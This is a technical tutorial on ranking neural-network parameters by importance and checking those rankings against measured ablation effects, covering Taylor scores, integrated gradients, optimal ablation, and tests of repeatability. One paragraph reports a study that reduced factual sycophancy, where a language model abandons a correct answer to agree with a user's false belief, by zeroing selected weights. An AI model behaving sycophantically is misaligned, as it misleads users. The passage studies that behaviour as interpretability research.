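# Checking parameter importance rankings against the measured effects of removing parameters

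## What a parameter importance score claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply a signal as it passes from one unit of the network to the next. The others are biases, which add a constant. To set these values, the training algorithm runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the outputs are worse. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if only that parameter moved slightly. It uses the gradient to shift every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training has converged when the loss stops falling.

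A parameter importance score assigns a number to each parameter, or to each group of parameters, such as a filter in an image network or an attention head (a block that moves information between words) in a language model. Sorting by that number ranks them from most to least important. Here, a parameter's importance means how much worse the network gets when the parameter is ablated, or set to zero. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla) defines a parameter's saliency as the change in the loss caused by setting it to zero and freezing it there. The earlier *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky) uses the same definition for whole units, subtracting the error with the unit from the error without it.

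Both papers then estimate that quantity instead of measuring it directly, because measuring it takes a fresh pass through the training data for every parameter. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) counts 4,224 feature maps (the output channels of filters) in the image classifier VGG-16. Removing them one at a time takes 4,224 evaluations, and trying every combination takes 2 to the power 4,224. Language models have billions of individual weights. An importance score is therefore an estimate of a measurement that takes too much computation to make in full, but anyone can make that measurement on a sample of parameters and compare the results with the scores.

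### Why anyone wants the ranking

The older and more common reason to score parameters is compression. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and even ResNet-50, a modest image network, takes up about 95 megabytes, as Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023) note in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*. Networks of this size are a burden on a phone or in a car. Pruning deletes the lowest-ranked parameters, usually by multiplying the weights by a mask of ones and zeros, in the hope that the smaller network performs nearly as well.

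The other reason to rank parameters is to learn how a network works. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies factual sycophancy, where a language model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a false one. Shapira and colleagues ranked individual weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by their estimated support for this behaviour and set 1,000 of them to zero in each model, about one in ten million of the eligible weights. The models then deferred to users less, including on questions and phrasings that weren't used to select the weights, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original. They also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights, which is justified only if the ranking identified weights that sycophancy actually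 depends on.

Mozer and Smolensky wanted to make networks both smaller and easier to understand. A newer use of importance scores is to choose which parts of a network to train further. In *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, Li and Bhaskara (2025) score neurons and then fine-tune only the highest-scoring ones.

These uses depend on different ends of the ranking. Compressing a network means removing the lowest-ranked weights, so the bottom needs to be right, but the order of the top thousand weights doesn't matter as long as none of them is removed. Someone claiming that certain weights are responsible for a behaviour needs the top to be right.

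### From the loss to a score

The simplest score is magnitude, |w|, the size of the weight with its sign ignored. It needs no data and no gradient, and the thought behind it is that a small multiplier does little. Mozer and Smolensky built a case where size misleads. Their network had four inputs, of which the first, A, predicted the output perfectly, so the other three were redundant. Training nonetheless gave the inputs weights that followed their correlation with the output: 3.15 for A, 1.23 and 0.83 for the next two, and almost nothing for the last. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, and removing the third input raised it by 0.06. The third weight was about a quarter the size of the first and mattered about a ninetieth as much. (Magnitude is still a hard ranking to beat in practical pruning.)

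The other common scores start from the loss itself. Write L for the loss, w for one weight, g for the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and H for its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope, its curvature and further terms of the same kind. If w moves by a small amount d while every other weight stays put, the loss changes by g·d + ½·H·d² plus terms in d³ and higher. Removal is the particular move d = −w, which takes the weight to zero. Substituting gives

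L(with w removed) − L(with w) = −g·w + ½·H·w² + higher terms.

The first-order score keeps only the first term on the right and drops the curvature and higher-order terms. It takes little compute, since a single backward pass, already part of ordinary training, gives g for every weight. Papers differ in how they treat the sign. Shapira and colleagues keep it when they look for weights whose removal would suppress sycophantic answers. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) uses the absolute value |g·w|, and *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) squares the product. The choice changes the ranking, because a weight whose removal would lower the loss is at the bottom of a signed list but can be near the top of an unsigned one.

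Optimal Brain Damage keeps the other term, ½·H·w², and drops the rest on three assumptions. The first is that training has converged, so the slope g is zero and the first-order term vanishes. The second is that the loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms can be ignored. The third is that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of their separate effects. This last assumption was made partly to save computation. The full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, had 6.5 million entries for the paper's network of about 2,600 parameters, whereas its diagonal, one curvature per weight, takes about as much computation as a gradient. The summed scores tracked the measured rise in loss until about 800 parameters, some 30 per cent, had been deleted, and underestimated it after that.

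Of the three assumptions, convergence has become the least realistic. Laurent and colleagues note that engineers now often stop training early to avoid overfitting, so there is no reason to assume the gradient g is zero. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that exactly zero gradients are rare in convolutional image networks. The fix is to restore the gradient term and score each weight by |−g·w + ½·H·w²|.

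Both Taylor scores approximate the loss near the trained value of w, but zero may be far from that value. Adding more terms does not fully fix this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat beyond that. At x = 2 the slope and curvature are both zero, so a score built from either would rate x as irrelevant, yet setting x to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

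Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to walk in a straight line from a baseline to the actual point, take the gradient at every step and add the results up. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it for inputs, such as the pixels of a picture with a black image as the baseline. The same formula applies to weights if the baseline is a network whose weights are all zero. With w now standing for the whole list of trained weights, and α running from 0 (everything zero) to 1 (fully trained), the score of weight i is

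IGᵢ = −wᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂wᵢ (evaluated at α·w) dα.

The minus sign makes a positive score mean that removing the weight hurts performance, as in the other formulas. In practice, a sum over perhaps 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral, and each evaluation gives the gradient for every weight.

### One weight, worked through

A network has a single weight w and the loss ½·3·(w − 2)². The loss reaches its minimum of 0 at w = 2. Removing the weight sets w to 0, which raises the loss to ½·3·4 = 6, so the ablation effect is 6.

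At the minimum, the slope 3·(w − 2) is zero, so the first-order score is 0 and treats the network's only weight as unimportant. The curvature is 3 everywhere, so the second-order score is ½·3·2² = 6. For integrated gradients, the slope at w = 2α is 3·(2α − 2), which averages −3 over the path from 0 to 2. Multiplying this average by −2, the change in the weight when it is removed, also gives 6.

If training stopped early, at w = 1, the loss would be 1.5 and removing the parameter would raise it by 4.5. The slope there is −3, so the first-order score is 3, while the second-order score drops to 1.5. Each score accounts for part of the increase, and together they add up to 4.5.

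| Quantity | What it leaves out | At w = 2 | At w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of removal | nothing | 6 | 4.5 |
| Magnitude | the loss altogether | 2 | 1 |
| First-order, −g·w | curvature and higher terms | 0 | 3 |
| Second-order, ½·H·w² | slope and higher terms | 6 | 1.5 |
| Both Taylor terms together | higher terms | 6 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | nothing, for a single weight | 6 | 4.5 |

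The two Taylor terms add up to the exact change in loss only because this loss is a parabola. Integrated gradients would be exact for any smooth loss curve, since integrating the slope between two points gives the difference in loss between them.

### What changes when there are many weights

In a network of any size, the scores of all the weights add up to the loss of the all-zero network minus the loss of the trained one. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. However, a weight's score is not the effect of ablating that weight alone. The scores are computed along a path that shrinks all the weights together, so the gradient for weight i comes mostly from networks in which the other weights have shrunk too, whereas ablating weight i leaves the others at their trained values.

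Two weights are enough to show the gap. Let the loss be ½·(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², with both weights trained to 1, where the loss is 0. Removing either one alone raises the loss to ½. Removing both raises it to 2. Integrated gradients split that total evenly and give each weight 1, twice what its own removal costs. When the loss is quadratic the discrepancy has an exact form: the entry for weight i equals its own ablation effect plus half of every interaction term it shares with another weight. (The second-order formula in the 2019 paper by Molchanov and colleagues contains the same expression before squaring, though for reasons of cost they fall back on the diagonal.)

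Importance scores can get the order of a ranking wrong as well as the sizes. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and the baseline at zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input and nothing to the second, even though setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics assigns half to each input, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". They also argued that the straight path is the only one that treats interchangeable variables alike. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply other sets of axioms to restore them.

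Integrating the loss gradient along a path that shrinks one weight and leaves the rest alone gives that weight's own ablation effect, but every weight needs a separate path, so the method saves no work over ablating each weight directly. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for whole neurons. It shrinks a neuron's weights towards zero in stages and adds up the size of the weights times the size of the gradient at each stage. Some neurons that began with a small gradient developed a large one as their weights shrank, which a local score misses. With 90 per cent of the parameters removed from a small image network and no retraining, this criterion left accuracy at 85 per cent, while the same product taken only at the starting point left it at 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes. But sizes are never negative, so stretches where the loss falls cannot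 cancel stretches where it rises, and the total is not the change in loss.

Some path-based scores for individual weights are defined more loosely. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) moves several of the network's internal activations along a path, instead of the weights, and states that it does not assume completeness. It checks the scores by setting the 10,000 highest-ranked weights to zero and measuring the rise in loss on the same 64 examples per task that produced the ranking. This is a real ablation but a weak test, because a ranking fitted to the quirks of those 64 examples would also pass.

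### Averaging before or after multiplying

Every score that uses a gradient involves an implicit choice about when to average. The loss is an average over many examples, and software computes it in batches, each with its own gradient. One can average the gradients and then multiply by the weight, or multiply within each batch, make the result positive, and then average.

At convergence, averaging before squaring gives every weight a score near zero, because convergence means that the average gradient is zero. If a weight of 2 has a gradient of +3 on one batch and −3 on the next, the mean gradient is 0 and so is the score. Squaring the product of gradient and weight for each batch first gives 36 both times, so the mean is 36. Molchanov and colleagues made this argument in 2016 for feature maps, with activations in place of weights. They argued that the mean of the first-order term tends to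 zero, while the mean of its absolute value stays proportional to its standard deviation. The 2019 paper describes the same problem within a single filter. When the filter was large, summing g·w over its weights and then squaring gave a score that correlated very weakly with the measured effect, so for such groups the paper squares each product before summing.

The squared score measures how much a weight's gradient varies between batches, and it no longer estimates the change in loss. It may still track that change. When the loss is a log-likelihood, the 2019 paper identifies the squared score with the Fisher information, which equals the curvature if the model describes the data well, and this makes it similar to the second-order score. But the squared score fails to track the change in loss if the network fits every example perfectly. In the one-weight case above, if each batch separately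 had its minimum at w = 2, every batch gradient would be zero and so would the squared score, but removing the weight would still raise the loss by 6.

Mozer and Smolensky reported a similar failure in 1988. They trained a network on a rule that covered fifteen cases and an exception that covered one, and the network learned to handle each with a separate hidden unit. A gradient score based on squared error ranked the exception unit slightly above the rule unit, 0.033 to 0.029, because the network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases so well that their gradients had nearly vanished. Switching to absolute error, whose slope does not shrink with the error, gave 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

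Shapira and colleagues can average the signed product because their 512 examples were chosen as instances of one behaviour, and the average gradient on such a set need not be zero. For the abilities they want to leave intact, they average absolute values instead, since a large change in either direction would be unwelcome. They use these estimates only to select weights, and they report effects measured after setting those weights to zero.

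Checking begins at that last step, because the formulas leave several questions open. Would the ranking stay the same if the gradients came from other batches or another training run? Does it match the measured effects of removal, given that the derivations hold for small steps and one weight at a time? Does it beat a trivial ranking, such as random order or plain |w|, that takes almost no computation? If it does all this, can its user claim that the lowest-ranked parameters are safe to delete, or that the highest-ranked ones carry out a behaviour?

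## Choosing the ablation that counts as ground truth

To check a score, an experimenter compares it with the oracle ranking, which orders parameters by the measured effect of ablating them. A network can have more than one oracle ranking, because the measured effect depends on how many parameters the experimenter removes at once, what replaces them, which change is measured and on which examples. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies that ablated parts of language models, and no two used the same method.

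### The unit

Measuring the effect of one ablation takes a forward pass (a run from input to output, with no gradients) on every test example. The table gives the number of ablations for Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2.6 billion parameters, based on counts from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). The times assume that one pass over the whole test set takes a second.

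| Unit removed | Number of ablations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single parameter | 2.6 billion | 82 years |
| Neuron (one row of a weight matrix) | 239,616 | 2.8 days |
| Attention head | 208 | 3.5 minutes |
| Layer | 26 | 26 seconds |

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes every word position separately. Its output reaches the rest of the network through one row of weights, so zeroing that row has the same effect as silencing the neuron. The number of attention heads is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, which is 144 for the older language model BERT (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026). At about one second each, the 4,224 filters in VGG-16 would take about 70 minutes.

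Most scores rank single weights, so removing single weights tests the scores directly. Testing a sample of 10,000 would take under three hours, but the effect of one weight among billions may be too small to distinguish from rounding error. Rows, filters and heads have larger effects, and an experimenter can measure every one. They also suit compression, because hardware benefits more from a missing row than from scattered zeros. But a large effect for a head doesn't show which of its weights matter. Testing whole layers takes even less time and reveals even less about individual weights.

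The kind of unit removed can also reverse a conclusion. Li and Subramani scored the parts of five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they selected the units that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of the examples and set them to zero. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own units reduced performance on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the units selected for other tasks. When the units were single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A second scoring method gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Someone who removed only heads and blocks would conclude that the tasks share their machinery, the opposite of what they would conclude from removing only neurons. So the ablation has to remove the same kind of unit that was scored and that the final claim is about.

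Much of the evidence on language models concerns connections between components rather than parameters. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component, while replacing the signal on one connection changes the input to only one. A circuit is a set of components or connections thought to carry out a behaviour.

### The replacement

Zero is the natural replacement for a single weight because a weight of zero passes no signal, pruning also sets weights to zero, and the scores in the previous section estimate the effect of setting the weight to zero.

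Another option is to restore the weight's value from an earlier checkpoint, which measures what training since then has contributed. This suits a claim about one stage of training, such as the claim that fine-tuning stored a new behaviour in certain weights. The effect can differ a lot from that of zeroing. In the one-weight network with loss ½·3·(w − 2)², zeroing the trained weight of 2 raises the loss by 6. If the weight was 1 at the earlier checkpoint, restoring that value raises the loss by only 1.5. A score that predicts this effect from the Taylor expansion must set the move d to the old value minus the current one, instead of −w. The result also depends on the choice of checkpoint, and the old value may work badly with neighbouring weights that have changed since.

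Mean ablation is easiest to understand for a component's output, which varies from one input to the next. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a head outputs 5 for every input. Setting its output to zero could badly hurt the network's performance, because later layers were trained with the 5 present, but setting it to its mean changes nothing. A network can therefore depend on a head that carries no information about the input.

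A weight has the same value for every input, but the signal it passes on, w times its input, varies. Replacing that signal with its average is the same as setting the weight to zero and adding that average to the bias, so mean ablation can be applied to weights too.

Zero is harder to justify as the neutral value for a component's output. Language models aren't trained to treat zero as "no information", and Miller and colleagues warn that zeros can push the network far outside the conditions it was trained in. Replacing the output with its mean, or with the component's output on another input (resampling), stays closer to those conditions. Both methods preserve whatever is constant across the chosen inputs, which helps to isolate a narrow task from general grammar but also leaves some of the component's contribution in place.

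How much the replacement matters depends on what the experimenter does with it:

- Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means instead of zeros. For sets of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97, and for sets of neurons at 0.86 and 0.80 under the two scoring methods.
- *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by their effect on recalling facts. The first MLP block came top under both replacements, though the size of the effect differed.
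- *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components that its method had selected, and zero, mean and resample replacement agreed to within seven points. It then kept only those components and replaced everything else. The network's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values.

Two ablation methods can give the same top component, or similar damage from removing a large set, and still rank single components differently. In the study that introduced optimal ablation, the ranking of single components depended on what replaced the removed component.

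### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a precise question: how well could the network have done on a task without this component? They replace the component's output by a constant a*, the same for every input, chosen so that the ablated network's outputs stay as close as possible to those of the intact one:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of 𝓛(output for x with the component fixed at a, original output for x).

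Here 𝓛 measures how far apart two outputs are. In practice, Li and Janson start with the component's mean as the constant and improve it by gradient descent, keeping all the weights fixed.

They argue for the least damaging constant by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing, as they call it, occurs when the replacement supplies false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may contradict what the other components have computed. Suppose a network has two possible inputs with opposite labels, and a single component tells them apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50 per cent for each label, which gives a loss of about 0.69. If an experimenter copies in the component's value from the other input, the network assigns the wrong label a probability of 100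 per cent and the loss is infinite.

Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all the information the component carried about that input. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, missing information can't explain the difference, so Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing and use the replacement that does the least damage. This can always be a constant, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage done by the constants it might take, and at least one of those constants does no more damage than the average. Optimal ablation therefore never gives a larger effect than zero, mean or resample ablation.

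Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling on the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model completes a sentence about two people with the right name. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives an apple to someone, the answer is John. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0 per cent of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7 per cent of the resampling effect.

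Effects can be smaller without changing the ranking, so the order of the components matters more here. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence using different names. Counterfactual ablation was the most trusted of the older methods, though it needs a matched sentence for every example. Its rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.907 with optimal ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation and 0.590 with zero ablation. Judged against counterfactual ablation, a score that predicted the zero-ablation effects perfectly would still get much of the order wrong.

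Whether the extra damage from replacing a head's output with zeros is an error depends on the claim being tested. If an engineer plans to delete the head and deploy the rest of the network, the network will receive zeros in its place, so all the damage counts. Optimal ablation measures how much the network depends on what the head computes about each input, so a head can score near zero even if it supplies a constant that the network needs.

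Li and Janson acknowledge that if every possible output of a component carries strong information about the input, no constant is neutral and some spoofing remains. They also note that the optimised constant might activate a mechanism the network didn't previously use for the task, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because unused mechanisms would waste capacity. The method also requires extra computation, because each component needs a small optimisation run and a set of components removed together needs constants fitted to that set.

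The method doesn't carry over directly to a single weight. A weight is already a constant, and the constant that best preserves the network's outputs is its own trained value, which gives every weight an effect of zero. The experimenter instead has to replace the signal the weight carries with an optimised constant, by setting the weight to zero and tuning the bias of the unit it feeds into. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods similarly add a trained bias where they have removed an activation.

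### The effect

Suppose that ablating weight A raises the loss by 0.3, ablating B lowers it by 0.3, and ablating C raises it by 0.1. Ranking by signed change gives the order A, C, B, so B is the first candidate for deletion. Ranking by absolute change ties A and B for first place, so C is the first candidate. Squaring the changes gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which produces the same ranking as absolute change.

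Absolute and squared changes in loss can rank removals differently when the experimenter computes them on each batch and then averages. For example, removal A changes the loss by 0.3 on each of two batches, while removal B changes it by 0.5 on the first and not at all on the second. A has the larger average absolute change (0.3 against 0.25), but B has the larger average squared change (0.125 against 0.09), because squaring gives more weight to rare large changes.

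Removing a parameter can lower the loss, even though training was supposed to find good values. Molchanov and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that training uses small random batches from a limited dataset and may stop at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. Even at a true minimum, only small changes are sure to raise the loss, and setting a weight to zero may be a large change. Removing a weight can also lower the loss on fresh data if the weight had fitted accidents of the training set, or on a single task if the weight serves other tasks.

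Molchanov and colleagues tested the Optimal Brain Damage score on the feature maps of ResNet-18, an image network. Their ground truth was the squared change in loss, so they squared the score to match. The squared score's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.90 across all layers. The signed score, which its inventors had prescribed for pruning, ranks the feature maps differently. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned with it, the network did badly. The feature maps with the most negative scores were removed first, which made the network less stable.

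The signed change shows whether deleting a parameter makes the network worse. The absolute or squared change is better for testing whether the network uses the parameter at all, since a large improvement also shows that the parameter had an effect.

The experimenter can also measure how far the ablated network's outputs move from the original ones, ignoring the correct answers. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Removing weight B improved the loss by 0.3, so it must have changed the outputs, and its divergence must be positive. Li and Janson prefer this measure partly because it needs less data, since a text shows only one next word at each point, whereas the original network supplies a probability for every possible word. In their example, a network adds noise to its answers without making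 them better or worse on average, so removing the source of the noise alters the outputs but leaves the average loss unchanged. Someone explaining what the network does needs to account for that noise, but someone compressing the network can discard it.

Task measures, such as accuracy or the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer, correspond most closely to claims about behaviour. But accuracy is too coarse to measure the effect of removing a single weight. On the 200 test examples per task that Li and Subramani used, it can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so most single-weight removals would probably tie at zero change. The probability of the correct answer registers smaller changes.

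### The data

Importance scores approximate a change in loss on the data used to compute the gradients, usually the training set, so measuring removals on that same data is the fairest test of the approximation. Testing any wider claim requires held-out data, which the 64-example test in the previous section lacked. Li and Subramani, for example, selected units on 1,000 examples and measured the damage on 200 others.

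Measuring an ablation's effect on examples of one behaviour makes the test more specific. Removing a weight that matters only for arithmetic may barely change the average loss over ordinary text but greatly increase the loss on sums. Removing a weight that matters for every task would also increase the loss on sums, so the experimenter has to measure the effect on unrelated examples to distinguish the two.

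*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines importance separately for each example. Part of a weight matrix is unimportant on an example to the extent that one can ablate it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Li and Subramani's results suggest this could matter, because a single ranking averaged over a task hides most of the variation between examples. When they took the top tenth of neurons for each example, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 per cent of each example's list.

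Data are used to measure an ablation's effect and, unless the replacement is zero or an old checkpoint, also to compute the replacement, whether that is a mean, a resampled value or an optimal constant. A mean over sentences of one kind preserves what those sentences have in common, which a mean over general text doesn't do. A mean can also preserve information about a single sentence if too few values are averaged. Li and Janson compute a mean for each word position, but only the longest sentence in their set reached the last position, so the mean there would have been that sentence's own activation. They pooled the later positions to prevent this.

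### Varying several choices at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested what happens when two competent analysts make different but defensible choices. The study used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification, and ranked connections between components, of which there are 32,491, instead of weights. Mahale varied seven things:

- the method for scoring connections
- the replacement
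- the altered sentences that supply replacement values
- the measure of effect
- the threshold for including a connection
- the wording of the prompts
- the seed, which here selects the sample of prompts

Every option came from published code. One scoring method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections found in either one. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of combinations) placed the behaviour in many components of the early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) placed it in a few components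 of the late layers.

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed 27.5 per cent of the time and the random ones 42.3 per cent. When all sizes were pooled, the random sets disagreed 67.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than the discovered circuits, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always yields the same statement.

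The 27.5 per cent figure is the better guide for checking a ranking, because comparing the top k of two rankings also holds size fixed. But it averages very different cases. Circuits of 5,000 or more connections never disagreed, while circuits of ten disagreed 45 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for random sets of ten.

No single choice accounted for the instability. Fixing the measure of effect helped most, reducing the disagreement from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the replacement reduced it to 70.1 per cent, and fixing the seed barely changed it. However, the interaction between the replacement and the choice of altered sentences accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale).

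Mahale acknowledges the study's limits. It covers one small model and one task, and a planned repetition on a second model, Pythia-160m, had not yet been run. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and these failures were uneven, so one of the four effect measures supplied 52 per cent of the results instead of the intended 25. The software didn't include optimal ablation. The seven choices also mix the scoring of connections with the measurement of their effects, so the figures don't show how much two oracle rankings would differ. The study didn't test whether single weights would give more or less stable results.

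### What to write down before looking at a score

Many ablations are defensible, so an experimenter who sees the scores first can choose one that agrees with them. Specifying the ablation in writing before seeing the scores protects against this. The details to specify depend on the claim, as these two examples for single weights show.

| Entry | "The lowest-ranked weights are safe to delete" | "The highest-ranked weights carry out this behaviour" |
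|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single weight | Single weight |
| Replacement | Zero, as in the network that will be used | Zero, then again with the average signal restored through the bias |
| Effect | Signed change in loss | Signed change in the log-probability of the behaviour's answer |
| Data | Held-out examples from the intended use | Held-out examples of the behaviour, and unrelated examples for comparison |
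| Further training | None before measuring | None before measuring |

The record includes the last entry because fine-tuning after removal instead measures how well the network can recover. The record should also list which weights the experimenter will remove, how many examples each measurement uses, whether averaging or squaring comes first, and where any replacement values come from. If a second ablation is equally defensible, the record should include it and commit the experimenter to reporting both results.

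Mahale's procedure is a good example to follow. Before the main run, Mahale put the analysis plan in a public, time-stamped repository, along with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also kept a separate log of every later departure from the plan, its date, and whether Mahale had already seen the result it affected.

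## How repeatable a ranking is across batches, seeds and checkpoints

An importance score comes from a limited set of examples and one checkpoint of one trained network, so other examples or another training run could give a different ranking. Testing for this comes before any comparison with measured ablation effects, because a ranking that changes from batch to batch cannot closely match any fixed ranking, including the correct one.

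Repeating a score before measuring an oracle ranking saves work, because the repeat takes far less computation. Without the repeat, a low correlation with the oracle ranking is hard to interpret, because the score may estimate the wrong quantity or may estimate the right one from too few examples, and more data fixes only the second problem.

### Batches

The simplest test keeps the network fixed and changes the data:

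1. Split the scoring data into separate batches, each as large as the one that will produce the final ranking.
2. Compute the score of every parameter on each batch.
3. For each pair of batches, compute the rank correlation over all parameters and the overlap between the two top-k sets.
4. Report the average and the spread over all pairs.

The batches need to be independent. Neighbouring words in a text are related, so splitting one text between two batches makes them more alike than batches of fresh data would be. *CoCurve* (2026), which presents a method for pruning groups of weights from language models, avoids this by resampling whole sequences instead of individual word positions.

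Spearman's rho, the usual rank correlation, replaces each score with its position in the list and correlates the positions. Kendall's tau is the share of parameter pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both depend mostly on the middle of the list, where most parameters are. Suppose two rankings of ten million weights agree except that the first 1,000 weights are swapped with the next 1,000. Rho is still 1 to ten decimal places, but the two top-1,000 sets share no weights. The experimenter should therefore compute the overlap for the set that will be removed, such as the top 1,000 or the bottom half.

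A correlation over the whole network can also be high just because scores differ between layers. If two rankings both place every parameter in one layer above every parameter in another layer of the same size, they correlate at 0.75 even when the order within each layer is random. Computing the correlation within each layer and then averaging across layers removes this effect.

Many studies report overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two random sets each contain a fraction p of all parameters, a parameter belongs to both with probability p² and to at least one with probability 2p − p². The index expected by chance is therefore about p²/(2p − p²), or p/(2 − p). This is 0.026 for two top-5% sets and 0.33 for two sets that each contain half of all parameters. An index of 0.4 would be far above chance in the first case but only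 slightly above it in the second. The index is also lower than the top-k overlap for the same pair of sets. For example, two sets of equal size that share 80 per cent of their items have an index of 0.67.

When data are scarce, experimenters often use the bootstrap, which builds each new dataset by drawing examples from the original one with replacement. This is a good guide to how much a single parameter's score varies, but it makes rankings agree too closely because the resampled datasets all come from the same original sample. Separate batches give a fairer estimate of repeatability. If scores were pure noise, averaged over independent examples, rankings from two separate batches would correlate at about 0, while rankings from two bootstrap datasets would correlate at about 0.5, because half the variance in each comes from the shared sample. With normally distributed noise, the top-5%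 sets from two bootstrap datasets would have a Jaccard index of about 0.14, compared with 0.026 for separate batches.

### The noise ceiling

Repeatability limits how well a score can match the measured effects. Suppose each score s is the sum of a stable part a, which is the same on any batch, and an error e that changes with the batch. Each measured ablation effect m is likewise a stable part b plus an error f. If the errors are unrelated to the stable parts and to each other, they increase the variance of s and m but add nothing to the covariance between them. It follows that

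corr(s, m) = corr(a, b) · √(var a / var s) · √(var b / var m).

The ratio var a / var s is the score's reliability. It equals the expected correlation between scores from two separate batches, since the two batches share a but not e. The effect's reliability is var b / var m. Because corr(a, b) is at most 1,

corr(s, m) ≤ √(reliability of the score × reliability of the effect).

This upper limit is the noise ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, it is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then suggest a correlation of 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71, between the stable parts. If a score's repeated measurements correlate at 0.25, the score can't correlate with the effects above 0.5, even if the effects contain no error.

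The formula's most fragile assumption is that the errors in the scores and the measured effects are independent. If the experimenter computes scores and effects on the same examples, one unusual example can raise both for the same weight, and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply when someone measures removals on the scoring data to test the approximation itself. The formula also assumes errors of similar size for all parameters, but large scores often have large errors. Finally, it describes Pearson correlation, so it is only approximate for ranks.

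The reliabilities must also apply to the amount of data used in the real comparison. If there is only enough data to compare two halves, the correlation r between them understates the reliability of the full set, which is 2r/(1 + r) under the same assumptions. For example, a correlation of 0.67 between halves gives a reliability of about 0.8 for the full set.

Estimating both reliabilities requires varying the score and the ground truth separately. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for rankings of training examples rather than parameters. It describes a software library that estimates how much each training example influenced a network's output. For ground truth, the library uses the outputs of networks retrained on random halves of the training set. It predicts each retrained network's output by adding up the scores of the examples in that half, then computes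 the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

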